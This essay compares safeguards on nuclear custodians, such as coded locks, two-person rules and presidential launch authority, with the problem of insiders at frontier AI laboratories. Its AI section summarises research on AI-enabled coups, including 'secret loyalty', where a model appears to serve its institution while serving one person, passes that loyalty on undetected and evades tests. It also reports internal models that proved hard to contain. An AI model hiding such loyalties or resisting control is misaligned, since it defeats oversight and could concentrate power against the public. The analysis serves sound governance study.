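# Guarding against insiders who hold decisive technology: precedents and what carries over to AI laboratories

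## What it means to guard against a custodian

A custodian is a person or body that holds a dangerous or decisive capability on behalf of someone else. Missile crews hold nuclear weapons for a government. Central bankers hold a state's power to create money, bank traders hold other people's capital, and a small number of engineers hold cryptographic keys that much of the internet's security depends on. Any of them could do great damage without breaking in, because they already have access. Armed forces, banks and states have tried many ways to give people such a capability without the power to misuse it, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same problem.

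### The Reggan test of April 1961

General Jean Thiry ran France's nuclear tests at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. His team was preparing the fourth test when four generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. By morning they had the support of about 25,000 troops. President de Gaulle ordered Thiry to bring the test forward from 1 May. Maurice Challe, who led the revolt and knew Thiry well, telephoned and asked him not to detonate the bomb. The physicist Yves Rocard remembered Challe saying, "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

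Thiry wavered for about a day. *A "Nuclear Coup"?* (Tertrais, 2013) reconstructs the episode from memoirs and interviews, and the witnesses disagree about whether he sided with the rebels for a time or only kept his answers vague. The commander of French forces in the Sahara joined Challe and told every unit in the region, including the test base, to obey him. Some soldiers at Reggan were fairly open about their sympathy for the rebels. The base commander kept his armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. The technical director sent the guarded convoy to the test tower empty, while an engineer drove the core of the device there in his own small car, a 2CV. Thiry's team fired the device at 6:05 on 25 April, four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up, in a sand wind that would normally have justified waiting. It yielded roughly one kiloton, though its designers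 had expected between 6 and 18.

Tertrais doubts that the device was ever really at risk. He finds no sign that the rebels planned to capture it, and thinks de Gaulle moved the date mainly to show who was in charge. Still, for a day, what happened to a French bomb depended on which side one general would choose.

Thiry was a custodian, and his principal was the French state. A principal is the person or body a custodian acts for and answers to. An insider is anyone with authorised access, from a junior technician to the head of the organisation, so Thiry, the engineers and the tank crews were all insiders. Collusion is when insiders who are meant to check one another act together instead, as Thiry and the base commander would have done if they had agreed to keep the device for Challe.

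Controls on custodians keep a capability in the principal's hands but do not restrict the principal's own purposes, so people can be hurt even when the custodian is loyal. Thiry obeyed the lawful government, and under its plan close to 200 soldiers held combat exercises beside the explosion, some of them driving tanks into the blast zone so that the army could study how they fared, according to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (2022).

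### Who might misuse it

Bunn argued in *Beyond Crises* (2013) that countries should protect their nuclear stocks against at least armed outsiders, a well-placed insider, and the two working together. Insiders also vary, so a measure that stops a junior technician may do nothing to stop the director.

A subordinate acting alone is the easiest insider to stop. In 1982 an insider at the Koeberg nuclear power plant in South Africa set off explosives on the steel pressure vessel, before the operators had loaded any fuel. A second person in the room, a lock whose code the worker does not have, or a log that somebody else reads might prevent such an attack. These safeguards work because everyone else in the organisation is still doing their job.

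Collusion defeats these measures, because a second signature adds no protection if the two signatories are working together. The plotters of 1961 had at least six regiments with them from the start, and the Sahara commander, who should have stopped them, relayed their orders. The usual answer is to require approval from more people and to pick them from units with different bosses and interests, so that a plotter has to approach strangers who may report him.

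The head of the organisation is even harder to guard against, because he or she appoints the second person, pays for the locks and can rewrite the rules. Bunn cites NUMEC, a private company in Pennsylvania that handled highly enriched uranium in the 1960s. Its poor records suggested that hundreds of kilograms had gone missing. Bunn doubts anyone will ever know for sure what happened, but he thinks the balance of evidence points to theft by senior management on behalf of Israel. He concludes that a site's protection against insiders must cover its leaders.

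At the time, the US Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for companies that held uranium. It assumed that they would look after the uranium because it was valuable. But its value to the owner was far smaller than the harm everyone else could suffer if enough for a bomb were stolen, and the assumption gave no protection if the managers were the thieves. A check on the head of an organisation has to lie outside that person's authority, such as an inspector whom the head cannot dismiss or a key that someone else holds.

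### What there is to control

Possession, use and decision are separate, as Reggan shows. Thiry's group had possession of the components, but that alone did not let them use the device. The core and the conventional explosives were in stores 200 to 300 metres apart, the machinery to join them was in the test tower some 50 kilometres away, and the military kept the key that started the machinery. Rebels who overran the stores would have had to design new ways to assemble the device and set it off. Specialists use the term "use control" for measures that stop someone who physically holds a capability from using it without authorisation.

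Paris gave the go-ahead, and the commanders on the spot then chose the day. Challe tried to influence the decision by telephone, which required no troops. Flying a regiment a thousand miles south would have taken soldiers from the coastal cities he needed to hold.

A weapon can be worth holding even if its holder never detonates it. The director of the technical team feared that the rebels in Algiers would use the device as a bargaining chip, and whether they could make it explode hardly mattered for that purpose.

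### What an AI laboratory holds

A frontier AI laboratory is a company or project that develops the most capable AI models. Its central possession is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The laboratory also has the training pipeline, which is the code, data and procedures that shape how a model behaves. It has unreleased models, including "helpful-only" versions with few of the usual safeguards, and the data centres to run large numbers of copies at once as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

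An executive who already directs the data centre can run the model at scale without stealing the weights, whereas a thief who copied them would still need a data centre. Someone who can alter the training pipeline can change what every later copy of the model does without removing any files.

Some of the people in charge say this worries them. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", citing their large data centres and their control over frontier models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The following month Fortune (2026) quoted him as uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

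Mills (2026) reported in a November Axios article, *AI employees sound alarm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that researchers have found the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think training should stop. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

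Her sources are anonymous, but part of the gap is visible from outside. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Restricting such models to internal use would keep them from strangers, but everyone able to use them would then be an insider.

### From a model to political power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few insiders might exploit that position. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. They argue that AI would remove that need if it could replace staff outright and beat the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. By 2030, they estimate, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system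 that computed as efficiently as a human brain. They name three risk factors.

One is *singular loyalty*, where an AI workforce answers to one leader. This can happen without anyone plotting it. A head of state might argue that military robots should naturally obey the commander-in-chief. A laboratory might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think further ethical limits would slow the work.

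In the covert version, called *secret loyalty*, a model appears to serve its institution while working for one person. It can also pass this loyalty on to the models it helps build, undetected by the tests meant to find it. According to the paper, a laboratory's own executives are the people most likely to arrange this.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people have capabilities nobody else can match. Rising costs may reduce the number of laboratories, the first to automate its own research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the remaining laboratories into one project. Access also narrows inside a laboratory. As models grow more dangerous, fewer employees are allowed to use them, and researchers whose work AI has taken over no longer need access. A chief executive can also demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity.

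Cutting the number of people with access is the standard protection against thieves and spies, but it also brings the laboratory closer to what Forethought fears most, a single person in control. Forethought would rather share dangerous capabilities among several bodies, such as auditors, safety institutes and different branches of government, with more than one of them monitoring how the others use those capabilities. It also wants written rules against helping with a coup, and security that holds against the most senior executives.

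They concede that a determined leader could remove many of these measures, but argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get the chance. Such a chance can arise by accident, as it did when Thiry found himself in charge of a nuclear device during a coup.

There are good reasons to think such a seizure unlikely, and Davidson gave several in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few in robust democracies. He called a coup by a company more speculative still. The precedents are mostly rich American firms meddling in poor countries, and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried it, since soldiers have to operate the weapons and rival suppliers would have to join in. A secret loyalty would have to survive tests that nobody has yet invented, which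 might be run years later if anyone had kept the weights. Armed forces inspect what they buy, and they would use a mix of hundreds of different systems. An executive who suspects that his models might be deceiving him has another reason not to give them an army. Exclusive access may not last either. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, predicts that rivals will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model before long, though it adds that a smaller group could then cause serious disruption. All three risk factors also depend on AI much more advanced than that of April 2025, and even the internal models that Mills described do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The historical points are weaker because they rest on a plotter's need for many willing people, which automation would change. The difficulty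 of hiding a loyalty is a stronger reason for doubt, but nobody yet knows whether detection or concealment will improve faster.

### Judging a precedent

For every method people have used to restrain custodians, we can ask whom it stops, what burdens it imposes, and what it assumes. A method may stop a lone subordinate but not a group or a chief. It may take money, cause delay, or keep people from acting when they need to. Insiders resist because of these burdens. Bunn recounts that American nuclear operators fought each tightening of security as needlessly expensive, and Forethought expects many of its own proposals to slow researchers down. A method's assumptions, which tend to go unnoticed until they fail, may include that the people checking one another are not friends, or that a theft takes long enough for somebody to see it.

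Storing the bomb's parts separately at Reggan would have kept a working bomb from rebels who stormed the base, but not from Thiry, whose own staff could assemble it on his order unless the civilian engineers sabotaged it first. Separate storage also added several hours of preparation, a delay acceptable at a test site but not for a missile force expecting attack. The arrangement depended on a thief having neither the time nor the engineers to build his own assembly mechanism.

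## Locks that keep a weapon's holder from using it

The French kept the parts of their device in separate stores at Reggan, and the Americans did much the same with their first atomic bombs. The nuclear core, or capsule, was removable, so whoever kept the capsules decided whether anyone could use the bombs. During the 1950s the United States gradually gave up that arrangement because it wanted weapons ready within minutes, and it then needed a lock inside the weapon.

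### How the military got custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the atomic stockpile to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces soon asked for it back. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), their main argument concerned command: General Kenneth Nichols wrote in 1948 that a single chain should run from the president to the units that would fight, because divided control might cause confusion and failure. He added that troops could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. President Truman left the bombs with the commission in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and called custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities".

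By 1950 one storage site, code-named Baker, had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs for the Commission. The eleven employees could hardly have stopped the soldiers from taking the bombs.

During the Korean War, in 1950, Truman let the forces keep bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission held the capsules at home, ready to be flown out. In 1951 he released a few capsules to the forces too. Eisenhower released many more, and in February 1959 he ordered the Commission to hand over custody of the last weapons already deployed with the forces. The Commission kept only a general reserve. By then the stockpile had grown from about 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 12,000.

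Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in, so a guard could no longer store the core in another building. He could at most withhold an arming plug, a small part the weapon needed to detonate.

### What inspectors found in Europe

In December 1957 the NATO allies agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for their own forces to use in a war. American troops would keep custody until then. NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without authority unless they used force, and did not specify how much force. With a weapon that was slow to prepare, such as the Honest John rocket, an American could keep the arming plug until the order came. Aircraft on alert had to be ready within fifteen minutes, so crews attached the bombs in advance.

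American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, and politicians disagreed about whether loading one onto an allied aircraft broke that law. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States no longer had sole custody once the bomb was on the plane. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that a parked aircraft was much like a bunker with a soldier outside, but not after "the wheels are up". The Pentagon held that the guards satisfied the law while the aircraft was on the ground, and that the president could let it take off if an attack was imminent.

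Holifield went to look in late 1960 with a subcommittee and the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew. The details of the best-known scene are uncertain, but at a German airfield the visitors found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to leave. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

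In a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield called the arrangement "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt". In their report, which reached the White House early in 1961, he and his colleagues accused the Defense and State Departments of not following the intent of the law, and complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress about the alert aircraft. They recommended a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks arming, on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

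### Always and never

American weapons staff talk about an "always/never rule", which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains in a footnote. Nuclear weapons must always work when they are supposed to and never detonate otherwise. These demands conflict because almost any safeguard against an unwanted explosion could also fail and stop the weapon from working when the president wants it to.

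Safety devices are meant to prevent accidents, while use control is meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorization. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two large bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb. Nobody aboard had meant any harm, so a better lock against thieves would not have helped.

Designers now surround a weapon's firing parts with a barrier that blocks stray electricity. Electricity can enter only through switches called strong links, each of which responds only to its own pattern of long and short pulses. Designers choose patterns that lightning or static electricity is very unlikely to produce. They also add weak links, parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail in a fire or crash before the strong links do. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear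 explosion to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any accident.

None of this would stop a trained person who wanted to fire the weapon. The pulse pattern is usually not even secret, because it only has to differ from anything that happens by chance. Use control has to work against somebody who knows the weapon and keeps trying, so a probability like one in a billion makes little sense as a measure of it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. A few parts help with both accidents and unauthorised use. For example, a sensor that keeps a warhead unarmed until it detects the acceleration of a launch helps if someone drops the warhead or steals it without the missile.

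### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things that a lock might be for:

1. stopping one psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

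Each was technically harder than the one before. Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt at least partly with the first. Nobody could yet guarantee the last, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

He also had the Commission price five programmes. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The most expensive, at about $23 million, covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces and of carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose this one in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) (NSAM 160). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else.

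Including American-held weapons was contentious. Officials at the White House and the State and Defense Departments wanted to treat all NATO forces alike. Holifield, whose committee had asked for the locks, thought this completely wrong. He wanted them where foreign troops or saboteurs might reach a weapon, and he thought putting them on American ships would only cause delay.

Wiesner conceded that the first equipment left "something to be desired". Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. For several other weapons, he proposed a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug's socket, or a safe that would destroy the plug if anyone forced it open.

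He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination, right down to the American officer beside the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and no better controlled. How much control the lock gave therefore depended on who had the combination.

### How the lock works

Much about PALs is still classified, but the basic design is public. Agnew's proposal of January 1961 put a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and ran a cable from it to a socket near the surface. A switch kept the arming circuits disconnected until the right code came through the cable.

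A crew needs a code from a higher headquarters to unlock a weapon, and a separate message with a valid order to use it. The codes that a president carries prove who is giving the order and do not unlock any weapon. On some locks, two people each know half the code. They enter it on a portable controller plugged into the weapon or on a controller in the cockpit. If the code is right, the switch closes and the crew can arm the weapon. In a modern weapon, the strong links must still receive their own signals before it can detonate.

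A four-digit lock has only 10,000 combinations. Someone who tried one every five seconds would finish in about fourteen hours, so later PALs limit the number of attempts. After too many wrong codes the weapon stops working, and the military must return it to the factory for reassembly.

A thief might also try to bypass the code by rewiring the weapon. Engineers attached the earliest permissive action links (PALs) to the weapon's electrical circuits, and they realised that a skilled person could wire around them. They placed later PALs deep inside the weapon, and on some weapons they added a protective skin that, if broken, triggers damage to parts the weapon needs to fire. Some weapons have a separate control that lets troops disable them by hand, for instance if an enemy is about to overrun the site.

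*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, reports the belief that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off one of these later designs without the code. One designer said that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Outsiders cannot test that belief, and not every weapon has all of these features.

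| Lock | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Some versions let two people hold half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, with a portable controller |
| Category B | 4 digits | Crews could enter the code from an aircraft cockpit |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited number of attempts |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes per weapon | One message could unlock a whole group of weapons; some codes were for training or for disabling the weapon |
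| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code |

### Why officers resisted, and what changed their minds

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that the locks had their uses, but he did not want the government to rush them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. He said communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would have weapons they could not fire, and the country would be "disarmed in effect".

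He had good reason for this. Holifield's inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. A task force under General Earle Partridge had worried about both halves of the rule. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, its members thought the safeguards on American-held weapons were adequate. They wanted weapons meant for allied forces to be better protected against seizure, and thought permissive links would help. They also feared that an attack could destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone had authorised their use.

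Officers eventually accepted PALs because they could move locked weapons more freely. Weapons packed into a few depots make an easy target, so in a crisis a commander wants to scatter them. Scattering unlocked weapons meant relying on more lone sentries and more allied pilots. Locks allowed the weapons to go out early, and the codes could follow if the president decided to use the weapons. Kennedy had made a similar trade in April 1962, when he approved more weapons for allied forces and, in the same directive, ordered the Commission to develop PALs as soon as it could.

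The locks still take time to operate during a launch. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The command wants to know how often crews would receive a valid order and complete every step in time, including PAL operations. But it leaves this rate out of its estimates of whether a weapon will reach its target and explode. The chance that the whole process works, from order to explosion, is therefore unknown, and Hayes thinks commanders may be too confident that it would.

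### A slow rollout

Some weapons had PALs by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the defense secretary then discovered that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. This was ten years after the completion date Wiesner had given Kennedy, and installing the locks took another two years. Even then, some of the equipment was crude. Stein and Feaver found that about half of the American nuclear weapons in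 Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981.

The long-range forces also got coded controls later, because the first worry had been about allies, but there were doubts about American officers too. In *Dark Sun* (1995), Richard Rhodes quoted a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, as saying, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." Bombers and land-based strategic missiles had coded controls by about 1977.

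Submarines went without coded locks for much longer. Nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons, and a code might not reach it. The Navy relied on keys and on procedures that required most of the crew. In 1997 it was still planning to add coded controls to its missile submarines. Their crews now need a code from outside to launch, according to the Department of Defense.

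Accounts differ on whether the land-based missiles had working locks before 1977. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks and then set the codes to eight zeros. By his account, the command cared more about being able to launch than about stopping an unauthorised launch, and the crews' checklist included making sure the dials still read zero. The Air Force later denied this, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman. Blair had worked with the equipment, while the Air Force had the records but also a reputation to protect, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right. If Blair was, inspectors could have found a lock on every missile even though the locks gave no control over its use.

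### The Soviet alternative

American officials first approached the Soviet Union about PALs in 1971 and found little interest. Reed wrote that the Soviets never had such locks and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". That may be too sweeping, since Anatoli Gribkov, a retired Soviet general, implied in *Operation ANADYR* (1994) that the Soviets had technical controls at some point.

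If watchers are the only safeguard, a weapon can't become unusable because a code failed to arrive. But watchers can collude, and a lock would still prevent them from using the weapon as long as they didn't have the code.

### What a lock depends on

Locks suit nuclear weapons partly because governments can count the weapons. From 1953 the Pentagon required one central office to know the location and condition of every atomic weapon in military custody, so technicians later knew which weapons needed locks. Nobody can copy a bomb, either. A thief who took one apart might recover the plutonium, but would then have to machine it and build a new weapon around it.

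The weapons are also almost always unused, so taking a few extra minutes to unlock them does no harm on an ordinary day. It is harder to keep a weapon both locked and ready for use. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before take-off and relied on a second coded control to stop anyone from releasing the bombs.

The code has to be kept away from the weapon, by people who will not hand the code over for convenience and who can still send it during a war. The lock can then stop a pilot, a guard or a thief, but not whoever has the authority to send the code.

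## Two-person control and the one person at the top

A coded lock does not stop misuse by people who are properly given the code, so American nuclear forces also follow a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have clearance, be certified by a programme that screens people for reliability, know the task, and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act. The Department of Defense considers the rule the most important part of procedural security.

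### What the second person has to do

A guard who could not tell a wrong procedure from a right one would not count as one of the pair. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires each member of the pair to step in at once if the other does something wrong, and to report it. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. A violation occurs as soon as one person alone has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing. The pair may depart from the rule in a real emergency, but a war exercise does not count as one.

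Two people who both have only interim certification cannot form a two-person team, and whoever controls the entrance to a zone cannot serve as one of the pair inside. The Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how to defeat a weapon's controls, from any team that could reach a weapon.

When a team leaves, it can put seals on switches and covers so that the next team will notice tampering. The people who install the seals do not store or count them.

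### Launching a Minuteman

Minuteman III missiles stand in silos across the northern plains. Two officers work in each launch control centre, a hardened underground capsule several miles from the silos, and monitor ten missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). Five capsules make up a squadron. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have gone at Delta One, a Cold War capsule in South Dakota:

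1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the speaker. The officers check that it is authentic.
2. They open a small red safe containing two launch keys. Each officer has put a padlock on it at the start of the shift, as the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* explains, so neither can open it alone.
3. They strap themselves into their chairs, insert the keys and read the codes aloud to each other.
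4. They turn the keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
5. The missiles stay put until a second "vote" arrives from another capsule or from an airborne command post.

The current procedure is similar. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button* that the crew first enables the missile with a code, then turns a key and three switches at the same time, which takes all four of their hands. A crew can vote to launch any missile in the squadron, but its vote alone is not enough.

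Another crew can also send a command that inhibits the launch, which makes it harder for two rogue crews to succeed. But the Air Force also worries about crews that would block a genuine order, so several crews together can override one that objects. If every crew in the field were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

### How much a second person adds

Suppose an officer would go along with an unauthorised launch once in 10,000 occasions. Nobody knows the real figure. If a second officer would go along just as rarely, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that both would is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

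That calculation assumes independence. The second number should be the chance that the second officer complies *given that the first already has*. If the second follows the first one time in ten, both comply 1/10,000 × 1/10 of the time, or once in 100,000. That is a thousand times more often than an independent pair would, and only ten times less often than one officer alone. Adding more people lowers the risk further, but if each newcomer follows the others one time in ten, it takes five people to match two independent ones.

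Adding people does not protect against an error that everyone shares. If a false order good enough to fool anybody arrives once in 100,000 occasions, the risk is at least that high whether two people check the order or twenty.

Requiring a second person also makes it more likely that a genuine order won't be carried out. If each officer would fail to act on a genuine order one time in 100, a pair would fail about one time in 50. The Air Force compensates with spare capsules and the aircraft, since any two votes are enough.

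### Why the second officer follows

One of the two officers outranks the other. The Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016) shows a practice key turn by a first lieutenant, who commands the crew, and her deputy, a second lieutenant. Wiese says commanders also train their deputies during quiet hours on shift. A deputy who suspects something is wrong therefore has to challenge his commander, who may have taught him the procedure.

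The two may also be friends after many long shifts together behind an eight-ton door. People find innocent explanations for a friend's odd behaviour, and reporting it could end the friend's career.

Routine makes compliance easier still. Minuteman trainees had 25 to 30 simulator sessions, some ending in the simulated launch of a whole squadron, according to the University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). This practice makes crews fast and accurate, but also makes turning the key an ordinary part of the job. Crews also pick up bad habits together. One missile officer recalled in an article carried by ZNetwork that the work drilled the Air Force Academy's rule against cheating out of him. If everyone takes the same shortcut, the second officer sees nothing unusual to report.

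Blair (2015), the former launch officer who described the codes of eight zeros, wrote that crew members had always slept on duty, against the rules, and that the Air Force ignored it. In the 1970s the Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews, who would have to go on alert more often, so it decided to let them nap. To compensate, according to the declassified Air Force history that Blair quotes, it removed the enabling code from the capsules in 1977 to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". From then on the code came with the launch order, so a lock did part of the second officer's job.

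Both missile launch officers must be awake when the blast door opens, because the visitors might be attackers. StrategyPage's *There Is A Place Where Fanatics Are Appreciated* (2013) describes two cases in which one officer opened the door while the other slept, once to receive a meal and once to let in a repair crew.

Both officers hear the same message and check it against the same kind of codes. A second capsule miles away reduces the influence of rank and friendship, but its crew would receive the same message, so the distance would not help against a perfectly forged order.

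### The president alone

When a crew authenticates an order, it confirms only that the order came through the proper channel, not that the order is wise.

The Congressional Research Service describes how the president would order a nuclear strike. In a crisis he would confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. He could choose a prepared plan from the "football", a briefcase that an aide carries, and would identify himself with codes on a card called the "biscuit". His advisers can argue with him, but he does not need their agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Markey and Lieu (2025), in *Statement on President Trump Assuming Control of the Nuclear Football*, pointed out that he need not even tell the defense secretary.

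The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement because an attack would leave little time to decide. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time needed for detection and launch, some analysts think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness".

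Two-person control gives little protection against a president's mistake, because the officers below him would receive a genuine order and have trained for years to carry one out. A launch on a terrible order is probably almost as likely as the order itself. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has pointed out that officers must obey only legal orders. But the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

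### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated rescue pilot who was training as a missile officer, asked in class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force pulled him from the course and told him that a launch officer had no need to know. Hering answered that he needed to know as a human being, and the Air Force discharged him. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in *How the End Begins* (2011).

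Hering's question was fair, but nobody could answer it where he asked it. An officer in a launch capsule cannot see the president, and if every crew waited until it felt sure of his sanity, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched. Someone close to the president would be better able to judge.

In August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the White House. No such order came, and the story rests largely on press reports and Schlesinger's own later account.

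General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, faced a similar worry in January 2021. Two days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, asked him what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre, went over the launch procedure, and made each of them confirm that it had to include him. In a memorandum to Congress that September, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Milley placed himself in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command, and said he would help to authenticate an order and make sure that the president was "fully informed".

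An official who secretly makes a president's order depend on his own consent takes a power that no law gives him. However good his reasons, he is an insider overruling his principal. One argument in his favour is that he can only delay a strike, not order one. If he blocks a first strike, the president can order it again the next day, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. That argument fails if the country is already under attack.

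By his own account, Milley stayed within his authority because he asked to be told and did not claim a veto. Schlesinger seems to have exceeded his. Orders to the forces normally went through the defense secretary, but his duty to pass them on did not give him the right to stop them, and Kissinger had no place in the military chain of command.

Neither arrangement offered much protection. The president could have dismissed either man or told the officers to leave him out, and the officers would have had to decide on the spot whom to obey. Who held those jobs was also a matter of luck.

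### Making the second person official

Congress could pass a law requiring a second decision-maker. The proposals concern first use of nuclear weapons, when the president may have days to decide. Almost nobody wants the requirement to apply to a response to a nuclear attack in progress, since there would be no time.

The strictest proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Congress by Sen. Markey and Rep. Lieu. It would forbid spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They first introduced it under President Obama, and Markey's office says it was never aimed at one party.

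A milder bill would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal, according to *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*, from Rep. Scott Peters's office. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* adds that the certification could be at most seven days old, and that the bill makes exceptions for a declared war, a confirmed nuclear attack and launch on warning. US Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022) was weaker still and would have required the secretary only to notify Congress.

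These bills trade speed against independence. A defense secretary can answer in minutes and keep the plan secret, but the president chose him and can fire him, so he is likely to go along. Voters choose members of Congress separately, and the president cannot remove them. But Congress is slow, and a public debate would warn the enemy.

Opponents also worry about deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly to deter conventional attacks on its allies. An enemy who expected Congress to refuse to authorize first use might risk such an attack. This is a serious objection to the Markey–Lieu bill, but a much weaker one to Peters's, because a loyal secretary could sign quickly.

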